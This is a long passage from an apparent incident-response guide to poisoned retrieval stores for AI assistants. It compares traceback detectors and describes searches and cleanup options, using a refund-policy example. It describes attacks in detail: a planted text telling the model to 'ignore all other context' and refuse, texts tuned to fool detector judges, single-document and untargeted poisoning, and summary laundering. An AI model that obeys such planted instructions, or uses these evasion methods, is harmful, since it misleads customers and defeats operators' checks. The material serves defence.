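RAGForensics missed between 36% and 88% of the planted texts in these tests. One missed text repeated a question about elephants and included an instruction to ignore all other context and respond only with the refusal. The judge cleared it, describing the text as simply restating the question and the refusal as a standard disclaimer.

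RAGForensics reliably caught planted instructions that demanded a false answer, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the failure. The more likely cause is that a refusal gives the judge no claim to match with the text. The stopping rule makes the problem worse, because RAGForensics stops once the judge has labeled five texts harmless. If the judge clears all five planted texts in the first round, RAGForensics stops without flagging anything.

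RAGOrigin measures how much more likely the proxy is to produce the refusal when given the text, rather than asking a model to judge the text. A command to refuse should raise that likelihood sharply.

An operator who has only RAGForensics could add a simple check for refusals by giving each text to the assistant's model separately and comparing the response with the reported one. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this, adapted from the RobustRAG defence, and it correctly classified 93% to 100% of texts in the four refusal attacks. It was much less reliable for false answers, where accuracy ranged from 54% to 99%. The check would therefore be a useful second test when the assistant has refused a question, but a poor replacement for the judge when the assistant has given a customer a false answer such as "90 days".

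## How far can the traceback results be trusted outside the benchmarks?

RAGForensics correctly classified at least 97% of texts in the main tests of its original paper, where every attack aimed to produce a false answer. When the same research group later tested it on attacks that make the system refuse to answer, it missed more than half of the planted texts on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A good result against one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a method will work against another. RAGOrigin has passed a wider range of tests, but its developers designed most of them.

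### Attackers who know the method

In two demanding tests of RAGForensics, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had read the paper and would try to mislead the method's judge model. Each planted text also claimed to support the correct answer in one test, and contained the correct answer in the other.

Zhang and colleagues tried to dilute RAGOrigin's scores by adding either genuine text about the question or planted text about a different question. They also added random strings tuned to lower both likelihood scores. In one further test, the planted text included an instruction to answer differently if the model recognized RAGOrigin's scoring prompt. In another, the attack required two planted texts to appear together.

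| Change to the planted texts | Method tested | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to support the correct answer | RAGForensics | 97–100% | 1–3% | 0–2% |
| Correct answer added | RAGForensics | 96–100% | 0–4% | 0–5% |
| Genuine text added | RAGOrigin | 98–100% | 0–3% | 0% |
| Text for another question added | RAGOrigin | 98–100% | 0–3% | 0% |
| String tuned against the scores | RAGOrigin | 97–100% | 0–4% | 0% |
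| Different answer to the scoring prompt | RAGOrigin | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Two texts needed together | RAGOrigin | 96–100% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The rows for added text and tuned strings cover nine attacks on Natural Questions. The two RAGForensics rows cover three question sets, and the last two rows cover five.

Some of these disguises probably weaken the attack. For example, if the attacker adds the correct answer, the assistant may use it. With no defence, the attacks modified to evade RAGForensics succeeded on 40% to 98% of questions.

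The RAGForensics tests used simple, fixed changes. A determined attacker could try many wordings on a similar judge and keep the one that worked best. RAGForensics also did worse when Zhang and colleagues gave it texts they had altered to fool RAGOrigin. After they added genuine text to the HijackRAG attack, RAGForensics missed 13% of the planted texts on Natural Questions, up from zero.

RAGOrigin's results have a different weakness, because two of its three scores measure how closely a text matches the question, and the modified texts in its tests generally still matched well. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to lower the embedding similarity, since that would also make the texts harder to retrieve. But a planted text only has to rank among the top K results. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, false passages often succeeded without including the question's text, so an attacker may be able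 to leave it out.

The test with paired texts has the same limitation, since each text in the pair began with the target question. RAGOrigin did much worse in the AttnTrace study by Wang and colleagues, where it missed most pieces of an instruction scattered through a long document. The attacks differ in other ways too, but the difference in results suggests that RAGOrigin traces multi-part attacks well only when each part looks relevant by itself.

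### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the tests plant five texts per question, often built around the question itself, and assume that users report errors honestly.

RAGOrigin remained accurate in several tests that departed from this design. Its accuracy was at least 97% with five more elaborate RAG systems, including one that alternates between retrieval and reasoning, and at least 99% after the attacker deleted every text containing the correct answer. Real incidents can differ from the benchmarks in other ways.

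Both traceback methods take one question and one answer, so they can miss the source of a false claim that carries over from earlier in a conversation. Suppose a planted document leads the assistant to tell a customer that the refund period is 90 days, and the customer then asks, "So can I return something I bought in January?" The assistant may say yes because of its own earlier answer, even if the second search retrieves no planted text. Tracing the second answer could then find nothing. The team should start from the turn where the false claim first appeared, using the search query the system actually sent. The benchmark study by Zhang and colleagues found that attacks are less effective in conversations, probably because the system rewrites each question before searching.

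**Long answers.** RAGOrigin averages the log-probability of the reported answer over all its tokens. Suppose a planted chunk raises the log-probability of the token "90" from −5 to −0.1 and changes nothing else. In a ten-token answer, the average rises by 0.49. In a 200-token explanation of how to return a product, it rises by only about 0.02. A genuine page that makes the rest of the explanation more predictable could score higher than the planted chunk.

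Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, and its accuracy rounded to 100%. Its accuracy was at least 97% when the reported answers mixed true and false statements. These results don't settle how accurate it is when a long answer is correct except for one wrong figure. The team investigating the incident can avoid that case by submitting only the false sentence to the traceback.

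In the benchmark study, Zhang and colleagues found that most searches on the standard Natural Questions dataset return only one text with the correct answer. But a company may have dozens of genuine pages on one subject, such as refunds. These pages match the question well and often agree with each other, so they can resemble a coordinated attack.

This problem affects TRACE, a detector introduced by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. TRACE raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across several retrieved texts. It raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary clean searches, but on 39% of 17 searches where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. RAGOrigin works differently, and adding ten relevant texts per question hardly affected it, though a test on a large collection of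 overlapping company policies would be more informative.

### A single planted document

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack that needs only one planted text per question rather than five. A language model writes a passage that covers everything the question mentions and how those things are related. It then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date, to make the false claim more convincing than the other documents or the answering model's own knowledge.

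AuthChain doesn't copy the question into the document, but the retriever found its documents almost as often as it found single PoisonedRAG texts, which do. *One Shot Dominance* reports average success rates across six models of 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions.

Leave-one-out is more reliable when an attacker plants only one document, because no second planted text can keep the false answer in place. RAGForensics doesn't need a group of planted texts either, since it checks each text separately. TRACE, however, looks for words that recur in several documents, so it may find nothing when only one is planted.

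RAGOrigin could also have trouble because it must divide the texts into two groups. Suppose one planted chunk causes the 90-day answer, and only the first block of five chunks reproduces it. RAGOrigin then examines ten chunks, for which the table gives invented scores.

| Chunk | Similarity | Question | Bad answer | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.33 |
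| Genuine 14-day policy | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.87 |
| Genuine page on sale items | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.50 |
| Average of the other seven | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.27 | −0.39 |

If the other seven chunks all score close to their average, k-means puts the first three chunks in the higher group. RAGOrigin then flags the planted chunk along with two genuine ones, including the page with the correct answer. The planted chunk stands out clearly only on the third score. A reviewer who sees only the combined score might delete all three, so the team should also look at the separate scores.

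A single-document attack also makes it harder to know when the search is complete. Benchmark researchers know that they planted five texts, but an investigator who finds one can't tell whether it was the only one or the method missed others.

### Wrong answers with no fixed target

Both methods assume that the attacker wants a particular answer, but in an untargeted attack any wrong answer serves the attacker. For example, if the seven planted refund chunks state periods of 30, 45, 60, 75, 90, 120 and 180 days, one customer could be told 60 days and another 45.

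If the team traces "60 days", the RAGForensics judge should flag only the chunk that supports it. The judge counts the other six as harmless, which helps end the search. RAGOrigin also stops early if the next block of chunks produces "45 days", because that answer doesn't match the reported one. RAGOrigin's third score also favours only the 60-day chunk. After the team deletes that chunk, the next customer may get a different wrong answer.

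Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reported answer doesn't contain enough information to identify the planted texts in an untargeted attack. They leave the problem to future work, as they do in their later paper on RAGOrigin. Tracing each wrong answer separately would help, but only after customers had reported all of them.

If the team knows the correct answer, it could instead ask the judge to flag every text that supports a refund period other than 14 days. A judge that made no mistakes would find all seven planted chunks, but it would also flag outdated pages and legitimate exceptions, such as a longer period for faulty goods, so someone would have to review the results. This method wouldn't work for questions with no agreed answer.

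### How much depends on the assistant's model

The same planted texts can produce very different incidents depending on the model that reads them. *Needle-in-RAG* sorted the answers from six models into traceable events (the model gave one of the planted answers), refusals, and other answers. The table shows the range across five attacks.

| Model | Traceable events, Natural Questions | Traceable events, MS-MARCO | Refusals, both sets |
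|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 86–95% | 51–69% | 0–3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82–93% | 52–58% | 0–5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72–92% | 50–65% | 0–12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40–86% | 42–57% | 8–55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48–57% | 32–40% | 21–49% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3–6% | 3–10% | 88–97% |

GPT-5 mini rarely repeated a planted answer, but it declined nine questions out of ten, which would make it of little use to customers. The figures also don't show whether it declined because the documents conflicted or would have declined those questions anyway. Running the same questions on a clean copy of the store would help show which.

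Refusals caused by conflicting documents may be harder to trace than the ones in RAGOrigin's tests. In those tests, the attackers wanted the model to produce a fixed refusal, so each planted text made that refusal more likely. If a model declines because a planted text says 90 days and a genuine one says 14, neither text would prompt a refusal on its own. RAGOrigin scores texts one at a time, so it could miss the conflict.

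A model that often declines to answer can also disrupt RAGOrigin's search for suspect documents, because it may decline during the replay even if its original answer to the customer was "90 days". The team could use a model that declines less often to choose the suspects, then confirm the result on the original model.

In the benchmark study, Zhang and colleagues compared ten models on Natural Questions and concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the others. The advantage was clearest against planted instructions, which succeeded on 65% of questions with Claude and 83% to 94% with the other nine. The basic PoisonedRAG attack, which uses false passages, succeeded on 56% of questions with Claude and 54% with GPT-4o, so a model that resists planted instructions may still be misled by a false but plausible policy page.

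RAGOrigin's accuracy changed little when the assistant used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo or a small Llama model instead of GPT-4o mini, but companies can now rent much newer models. Results from the older models may not carry over, because GPT-5 mini, the most recent commercial model in these studies, behaved very differently from GPT-4o mini when it was tested in May 2026.

### Tests by other researchers

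Chen and colleagues, of a Taiwanese university, IBM Research and Hon Hai Research Institute, provide an outside check on RAGForensics. They rebuilt it to compare it with TRACE, using three small open models as judges. The attack was the standard version of PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts per question. The table shows the share of attacked questions on which RAGForensics detected the poisoning in their tests.

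| Judge | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 99% | 86% | 97% |
| Phi-4 mini | 92% | 85% | 93% |

In the main original tests, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of individual planted texts. The new figures count questions, so they aren't directly comparable. If one flagged text was enough to count as a detection, the new results are noticeably worse, because RAGForensics would fail on a question only if it missed every planted text it examined. The smaller judges are one likely reason. Researchers also have less incentive to tune a rival's system than their own. The comparison gives no false positive rate for RAGForensics.

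The result still supports the basic approach, since a separate team got it to work on most questions with models small enough to run on a company's own hardware. It doesn't cover refusals, single documents or attackers who know the method.

The AttnTrace study is a more useful outside test of RAGOrigin than *Needle-in-RAG*. Although RAGOrigin mostly missed the scattered instructions, it found nearly all the texts planted by the standard PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions. *Needle-in-RAG* also reused both traceback methods, but it scored them at the character level, so its results are a poor guide to how accurately they identify whole texts.

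## How does one confirmed text lead to its source and to the attacker's other texts?

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin start from a reported question, so after the refund complaint they can find at most the seven planted refund chunks. To find the other five, the team has to start from the confirmed texts. It can search the store for similar content and check the ingestion log for anything else from the same source.

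The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for poisoned RAG metadata has steps for quarantining the flagged item, reviewing its tags and rebuilding the index, but none for finding related items.

Suppose two of the planted refund chunks also give a false support number, 555-0142, and the other five are as follows.

| Subject | Content | How it entered the store |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Nearly the same wording as a planted refund chunk | Same account as the refund chunks |
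| Locked accounts | New wording with the same false support number | An employee's stolen account |
| Cancellations | A false rule in German | Same account as the refund chunks |
| Delivery | One false sentence in a genuine page | The stolen employee account |
| Store credit | A guide that repeats the 90-day claim | The attacker had the company's AI agent write it from a false refund document |

### Searching for the same wording

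The quickest search is for chunks with the same hash as a confirmed text. It finds exact copies under any file name or account but misses edited ones. The team can catch trivial variants by converting every chunk to lowercase, removing punctuation, extra spaces and invisible characters, and hashing it again.

A copy with different chunk boundaries will also have a different hash, because overlapping chunks share text without being identical (Schelpe, 2026, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). In that study, removing exact copies shrank a set of 22.2 million passages from public retrieval datasets by only 0.16%, but shrank a collection of Wikipedia revisions, paper versions and forum answers by 24%. A company store that keeps old page versions is closer to the second collection, so one altered paragraph may be in several versions.

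To find near-copies, a program can cut each text into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words or characters. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, "Customers may claim a refund within 90 days of purchase" contains eight three-word shingles, from "customers may claim" to "days of purchase". The table compares this planted sentence with three others.

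| Sentence | Shared shingles | Different shingles in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers may claim a repair within 90 days of purchase (planted) | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Customers may claim a refund within 14 days of purchase (genuine) | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| You have three months to send an item back for your money (planted) | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Shingles measure reused wording, so the genuine policy scores as high as the planted repair rule and the paraphrase scores zero. A reviewer still has to check what each matching text claims.

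MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity without comparing full lists of shingles. A program applies a hash function to every shingle in a text and keeps the smallest value, then repeats this with other hash functions. For each function, the chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals their similarity. In the repair example, the smallest value across both sentences is equally likely to come from any of the eleven shingles, and five of those are in both sentences, so the chance is 5/11. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) used MinHash to detect articles written from a template, which an attacker producing many texts may also use.

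Large projects add a step called banding to avoid comparing every pair of texts. As *SEDD* (2025) explains, the program divides each list of MinHash values into bands and compares only texts that agree on at least one whole band. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which cleaned training data for language models, used 14 bands of eight values and a similarity threshold of 0.8. With those settings, the chance of comparing two texts with similarity s is

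1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that banding flags a pair of texts is 92% at a similarity of 0.8 but only 2.5% at 0.45, so a team that reused these settings would almost certainly miss the planted repair rule. The team doesn't need banding, because comparing seven confirmed texts with 100,000 chunks takes only 700,000 comparisons, while comparing every pair of chunks would take about five billion. It can calculate each similarity directly and choose a lower threshold.

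Jaccard similarity is also low when a planted passage is part of a longer chunk. If the passage has 60 words and the chunk has 300, they share 58 of 298 three-word shingles, a similarity of 0.19. Containment, the share of the passage's shingles that appear in the chunk, is a better measure here because it is 100%. If a chunk boundary cuts the passage in half, each of the two chunks still contains nearly 50% of the passage's shingles.

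Copies of the same text can share little wording even when nobody is trying to hide the copying. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) studied historical articles that different newspapers had taken from the same story. Because of scanning errors and editors' cuts, two versions shared on average only 30% of their three-word sequences, and 19% of pairs had no ten-word sequence in common. An attacker who asks a language model to rewrite each text could easily leave even less shared wording.

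### Searching for the same meaning

Embeddings can match texts that share no wording. Silcock and colleagues trained an encoder to recognize newspaper articles that came from the same original, then compared its groupings with those of human reviewers. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match and random grouping scores about zero, the encoder scored 91.5 and MinHash-style hashing scored 73.7. An ordinary retrieval encoder may do worse than one trained for the task. The newspapers also weren't trying to hide their copying, as an attacker might.

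An embedding search for paraphrases of the 90-day claim will also return the genuine policy. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models a question and two answers that differed only in a number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Embeddings also handle negation badly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have very similar embeddings. The team can have a language model check which of the returned texts make the false claim, but they have to give the model the correct policy.

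The larger problem is that embeddings mostly group texts by subject. The nearest neighbours of a refund chunk are other refund chunks, most of which the traceback has already examined. Embedding search can help find a paraphrase of the 90-day claim, or a German version if the encoder handles both languages. A search that starts from a refund chunk is much less likely to find a false delivery rule.

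### Searching for shared details

A shared phone number, web link, bank account, invented institution or unusual instruction to the model can connect texts on unrelated subjects. Scammers need customers to reach them, so they can't vary the contact details as freely as the wording. Translation usually leaves these details unchanged.

The team should search for details that are rare in the store. The phrase "90 days" might appear in 800 chunks, including warranties and payment terms, but the phone number 555-0142 might appear in only a handful. The search must also match other formats, such as "555 0142", and shortened links that lead to the same site. To find hidden instructions, the team must search the text that the parser extracted.

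A match doesn't prove that a chunk is malicious. The company may have published a warning about the false number, and deleting that warning would help the scammer. The search finds nothing if the attacker uses a new number for each text or plants a false rule that needs no contact details.

### Replaying past questions

The team can use the answer log to find planted texts that resemble the confirmed ones in neither wording nor subject. It can run past questions from the log, starting with those on related subjects, against two copies of the index, one saved before the first known malicious import and one current. It then looks for chunks that appear in the top five only in the current copy. This search needs only the retriever, so the team can check many questions with little compute and generate answers only for those whose top five changed.

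Most changes will be legitimate updates, so a reviewer has to check them. Replay also misses texts planted for questions nobody has asked, and attacks that need a trigger word that isn't in the log.

Running a poisoning detector over the whole log would produce too many false alerts. Chen and colleagues warn that false alerts from TRACE outnumber true ones when poisoning is rare. They measured a 13% false-alarm rate. If one past question in 1,000 had drawn on planted texts, the team would get about 130 false alerts for each true one at that rate, even if TRACE missed nothing.

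Replay can also reveal hubs, chunks that the retriever returns for an unusually wide range of questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that compares how often each item appears in search results with the median for the store, and checks whether the questions come from different subject groups. Glossaries and overviews are natural hubs (*When Global Gating Is Enough*, 2026), so items with high scores need review. The scanner may miss PoisonedRAG texts because each targets only one question.

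| Search | What it can find | What it misses | Innocent texts it may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical chunks | Any edit or different boundary | Few |
| Shingles | Copies with small edits | Paraphrases and translations | Genuine pages in the same format |
| Embeddings | Paraphrases, and translations if the encoder is multilingual | Texts on other subjects | Correct pages on the same subject |
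| Shared details | Texts on any subject with the same number or link | Texts with new details or none | Warnings that quote the detail |
| Replay | New texts that affect past questions | Questions absent from the log | Honest updates |

### From the chunk to everything else from its source

A search through the records doesn't depend on what the other texts say. The confirmed chunk's hash leads to its entry in the ingestion log, which gives the origin details described earlier. The investigator follows these upwards from the chunk, then searches outwards at each level:

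1. **Parent document.** The other chunks of the same document may contain more false claims.
2. **Revision history.** If the document used to be correct, the history shows which edit introduced the false text, and who else's edits need to stay.
3. **Import job.** Documents from the same batch may have come from the same upload or folder.
4. **Account or web address.** This covers texts from other days and on other subjects.
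5. **Connector.** A connector may serve thousands of innocent authors, so this level is useful mainly when the connector itself was compromised or misconfigured.

The team should start with the narrowest source that explains how the text got in. Suppose the false refund documents came through a wiki connector that supplied 60,000 chunks, most of the store. If the team treated the connector as the source, it would have to review all of them, which would take 5,000 hours at five minutes per chunk. Filtering by the wiki editor's name would reduce the list to a few dozen chunks.

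A search by account can miss texts that the attacker uploaded from other accounts. Sign-in addresses, devices, upload times and file metadata may connect these accounts, but unrelated users on the same office network may also share a sign-in address. The team should therefore look for more than one connection before treating two accounts as the same source.

Such searches only work if the record goes back far enough. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, call a record "lineage-complete" when it identifies the original write and every earlier version that a text depends on. They suggest the format W3C PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. A record of only the latest import would lead no further than the program that copied the text.

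### Sources that change after approval

A trusted source can become malicious. In a split-view attack, the attacker alters a web page after the operator chooses to include it. In a front-running attack, the attacker posts false content shortly before a scheduled import and deletes it afterwards.

Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) describes how someone could plant false information in Ask Astro, an open-source support chatbot, by using several fake accounts to post a complete forum discussion, waiting for the import and then deleting the thread. Ask Astro had no process for passing deletions on to its vector database, so the false discussion would remain there after forum moderators could no longer see it. An investigator who visited the thread's web address would find nothing and would need the archived text and the import time.

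When a page changes after approval, the team should start the search from the last version it can confirm as correct and the first false one, rather than from the approval date. If the knowledge base imports the page weekly, those versions may be seven days apart, and the team should check everything from that site during that gap. Correcting the live page later doesn't remove the false version already stored in the knowledge base.

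The author's name in a document can also be false. Ask Astro joined the comments in each GitHub discussion into one block of text. Trail of Bits found that a commenter could imitate the block's formatting and forge an entire discussion, including comments that seemed to come from official staff. The developers have fixed this flaw. Ask Astro also stored only one web address per discussion, so even an accurate record would lead to the thread but not to the person who wrote a particular comment.

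If the attacker stole an existing account, most of its documents may be genuine. Suppose an employee has added 338 legitimate chunks over four years, and sign-in records show a new device three weeks ago. The team can first review the 26 chunks that the account has added or changed since then. The attacker may have had access before the first suspicious sign-in, so the team should search further back if it finds malicious edits near the start of that period.

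Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, found that searching for entries from untrusted sources missed malicious instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate entries from trusted sources. The delivery page in the example is such a case, and investigators can separate the false sentence from the employee's own work only by checking the page's revision history.

### Copies with a trusted label

Laundering occurs when a copy or summary of an untrusted text appears to come from a trusted source. An employee might paste the 90-day rule into an official FAQ, or an AI agent might summarize a false web page and save the result as its own note. The new text repeats the claim without recording where it came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking only the retrieved wording can't recover an origin that the system discarded earlier.

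Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which this can happen to an AI agent's stored memory:

- The agent rewrites untrusted text in its own words.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied.
- An attacker plants several texts that seem to confirm each other.

The same things can happen in a shared knowledge base. The source field of the store-credit guide will lead an investigator to the company's own agent, which normally writes reliable guides.

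Summaries can lose their origins even when the attack does no visible harm. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which the attack succeeded only 8.3% of the time, but the laundering rate was 99%. A lack of bad answers is therefore weak evidence that an agent's notes are clean. Filtering memories by provenance failed when it was done after the agent had summarized them.

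When a session grows too long for the model to read, some agents must replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that this is harder to control than ordinary memory, because the summarizer must process the whole session and cannot choose to store only trusted material. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) derives a limit on how well any text-only check can tell laundered records from legitimate ones.

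Louck's design records the origin of a text when the system writes it, and gives the output the lowest trust level of any input. If an agent combines a signed company policy with an anonymous web page, the result is untrusted. When a tool's workings are unknown, everything passed into it counts as an input. Louck checked the design with a program in a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, then argued by hand that it holds for larger systems. In tests with eight models, it blocked every attack, while laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. These tests covered actions such as payments. The design doesn't stop an untrusted note from influencing an ordinary answer.

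Recording inputs also lets an investigator search for everything derived from a confirmed text. The search returns more innocent texts when the summarizer reads more at once. Lin and colleagues cite a test of LinEra, a system that deletes every stored memory whose recorded sources include a deleted text. Deleting 1% of conversation turns removed 73% of the memories when the agent summarized whole sessions, but 3.8% when it summarized four turns at a time. A search by recorded inputs would flag the same share of memories, although many may contain nothing from the deleted turns.

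If nobody recorded the inputs, the answer log may help. The team can search for every prompt that contained the hash of a confirmed text, then check whether the system saved any output from those sessions. This won't find a paragraph that an employee copied by hand, so the team also has to return to the content searches and look for matching texts added after the original.

### What records and signatures prove

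A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given text and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It is stronger evidence of origin than a name in a log, but like the other records, it has limits.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching content hash | This is the text that the model read | Who wrote it |
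| Account name in the log | Someone used this account | Whether its owner did |
| Valid signature | The key was used on this text, which hasn't changed since | Whether the text is true, or someone stole the key |
| Trusted timestamp | The text existed by this time | When somebody wrote it |
| List of inputs to a summary | The summarizer received these texts | Which one supplied the false claim |

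Louck's guarantees also depend on the system labelling each origin correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, the system will label the attacker's texts as trusted. To limit the damage, Louck's design requires two independent trusted sources before an untrusted value can trigger an action, unless the user approves that specific action. Two copies of the same web page wouldn't count as two independent sources.

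Even a complete record may not identify the attacker. In the refund case, the log records that an employee's account changed the delivery page. The employee may have done it, or someone may have stolen the password, used an unlocked computer or tricked the employee into uploading a file. An attacker might also choose an account to frame its owner. An internet address may not identify the attacker either, because it may belong to a shared network or a service that hides the user's location.

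The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance separates reconstructing what happened from attribution, which includes identifying the actor, judging whether the attack was targeted and comparing it with known threats. Attribution may require sign-in logs, payment records or information that a service provider will release only to the police. The refund team doesn't need a name to block the account and find its texts, and it shouldn't accuse the employee based on the ingestion log alone.

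### Combining the searches on the refund example

The team starts with the seven refund chunks that RAGOrigin found and applies the searches in order. The next table gives invented but plausible results, counting each chunk only the first time it appears.

| Search | New planted chunks | New legitimate chunks to review | Planted chunks found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hash | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Shared shingles | 1 (repairs) | 8 | 8 |
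| Embedding neighbours | 0 | 90 | 8 |
| False support number | 1 (locked accounts) | 2 | 9 |
| Account behind the refund chunks | 1 (cancellations) | 11 | 10 |
| Stolen account, last three weeks | 1 (delivery) | 24 | 11 |
| Texts derived from confirmed chunks | 1 (store credit) | 6 | 12 |
| Replay of past questions | 0 | 15 | 12 |

The searches find all five missing chunks but also return 156 legitimate ones, which make up 97% of the new candidates. Reviewing all 161 at five minutes each would take more than 13 hours. Over half of that time would go to results from the embedding search, which finds no new planted chunks because the remaining ones concern other subjects. Searching the stolen account's full history would add 314 legitimate chunks and 26 hours of review.

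The order matters because each discovery can start another search. The team finds the stolen account through the support number, then finds the altered delivery page through that account. If the attacker had used a different number for locked accounts, the team could have missed both chunks. The agent's session log might still have led to them if the attacker had used the stolen account to request the store-credit guide.

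The team could repeat the searches from each newly confirmed text until a round finds nothing more. This could still miss a planted text whose wording, account and contact details all differ from those of the confirmed texts. Published tests don't give a reliable estimate of that risk because they mostly measure these searches separately and on other tasks, such as removing duplicates from training data.

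## How are planted texts removed without losing legitimate content?

The refund team now has a list of twelve planted chunks. Ten contain nothing worth keeping. The other two, from the altered delivery page and the AI-written store-credit guide, mix false and genuine text, so deleting all twelve would remove some of the company's own information.

The table compares the team's options, assuming that the delivery page has eight chunks, the guide has four, and each of the other planted chunks is a separate document. The attack is also assumed to have begun three weeks ago, with 1% of the store's 100,000 chunks changing each day, as in the earlier storage estimate.

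| Option | Planted chunks dealt with | Legitimate content lost | Planted content that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the chunks | 12 | Genuine parts of two chunks, until the team restores them | Texts nobody has found |
| Delete the chunks | 12 | Genuine parts of two chunks | Texts nobody has found, including pieces in neighbouring chunks |
| Delete the documents | 12 | Ten whole chunks and the genuine parts of two | Texts in other documents |
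| Edit out the false passages | The two mixed chunks | Little, if the edit is right | False wording outside the edited passage |
| Purge both accounts | 11 | At least 349 chunks | The store-credit guide, and texts from other accounts |
| Restore a snapshot from before the attack | 12 | Up to 21,000 additions and edits | Anything planted before the snapshot |

### Quarantine, deletion and editing

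Quarantine suits doubtful cases because the team can reverse it. Munirathinam's memorywire, a format for AI agents' memory operations, includes a recovery tool whose removals are reversible by default. The tool also has a preview mode that lists every action before the operator commits, which would be useful in any cleanup program.

The retriever must exclude quarantined chunks before it selects the top five. If it filters afterwards, the filter removes the chunks at ranks 1, 2 and 4 for the refund question, and the model receives only two. Munirathinam found a similar fault while testing memorywire. The search picked its top results from all the stored memories before applying the filter, which could leave no results.

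Deleting a chunk can remove too little as well as too much. If a chunk boundary cuts through a false passage, or if chunks overlap, part of the passage may remain in a neighbouring chunk. Deleting the whole document would remove the whole passage, but the company would also lose its entire delivery page.

*Needle-in-RAG* describes a tradeoff between removing too much text, which makes the assistant less useful, and removing too little, which leaves the attack partly in place. A short planted phrase can start working again when the operator splits the documents differently or a customer rewords the question.

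Editing avoids the choice if the team knows exactly what the attacker changed. RAGCharacter's span search can help locate the change, but the team shouldn't just delete the span it returns. Suppose the delivery page used to say that customers could return damaged parcels free of charge, and the attacker inserted "after paying a €20 handling fee". Masking "€20" may be enough to stop the assistant quoting that amount, but deleting only those characters would leave the fee requirement on the page. The team should compare the page with its last correct version and have the page's owner approve the result.

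### Purging a source

A purge removes everything from an account, website or feed, so it can catch planted texts that the team has not recognised, and nobody has to judge each text separately. The account behind the refund chunks supplied nine planted chunks and at least 11 legitimate ones, so purging it would lose little legitimate content.

The stolen employee account supplied two planted chunks and 338 legitimate ones. Purging only what the account added or changed in the last three weeks would remove both planted chunks and 24 legitimate ones. That saves most of the employee's work, but it depends on the team having the right date for the theft.

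Neither purge removes the store-credit guide, because its recorded source is the company's own agent. Purging all of the agent's documents as well would remove every reliable guide it has written.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole store. Restoring one brings back originals that the attacker overwrote and removes every planted text added after the snapshot, including any that nobody has found.

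Restoring an earlier copy of the store also discards the legitimate changes made since then. At 1,000 changes a day, the team would lose about 21,000 additions and edits from three weeks of updates in order to remove twelve chunks. Some of the restored pages would be out of date, and Ahmed and colleagues found that outdated pages mislead models too. The restored store would also contain documents that the company had deliberately deleted, perhaps after a privacy request, so the team would have to delete them again.

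If the attacker had access before the first suspicious sign-in, the snapshot may already contain planted text. The team loses another 7,000 changes for each extra week it goes back, and it may have no good way to know how far back to go.

The team can instead open the snapshot separately and copy out only the documents that the attacker overwrote. This can still lose legitimate work. Suppose the attacker altered the delivery page on Monday and a colleague added a courier to it on Thursday. Restoring Sunday's version would remove the courier, so it is safer to reverse only Monday's edit. If both people changed the same sentence, somebody has to decide what it should say.

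The team can also restore the full snapshot and then repeat only the legitimate imports. This requires the original files, the ingestion log and a reliable list of what to leave out. The team also needs to control who can start a restore. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists rollback as a separate attack surface, and an attacker who could trigger one might use it to erase recent corrections.

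### Selective undo

Database researchers worked on this problem long before RAG existed. *Rewriting histories* deals with malicious transactions (groups of changes) that a database has already accepted as complete. A full rollback undoes good transactions along with the malicious ones. The paper's algorithm rewrites the recorded sequence of transactions so that the operator can undo the malicious ones and keep good work.

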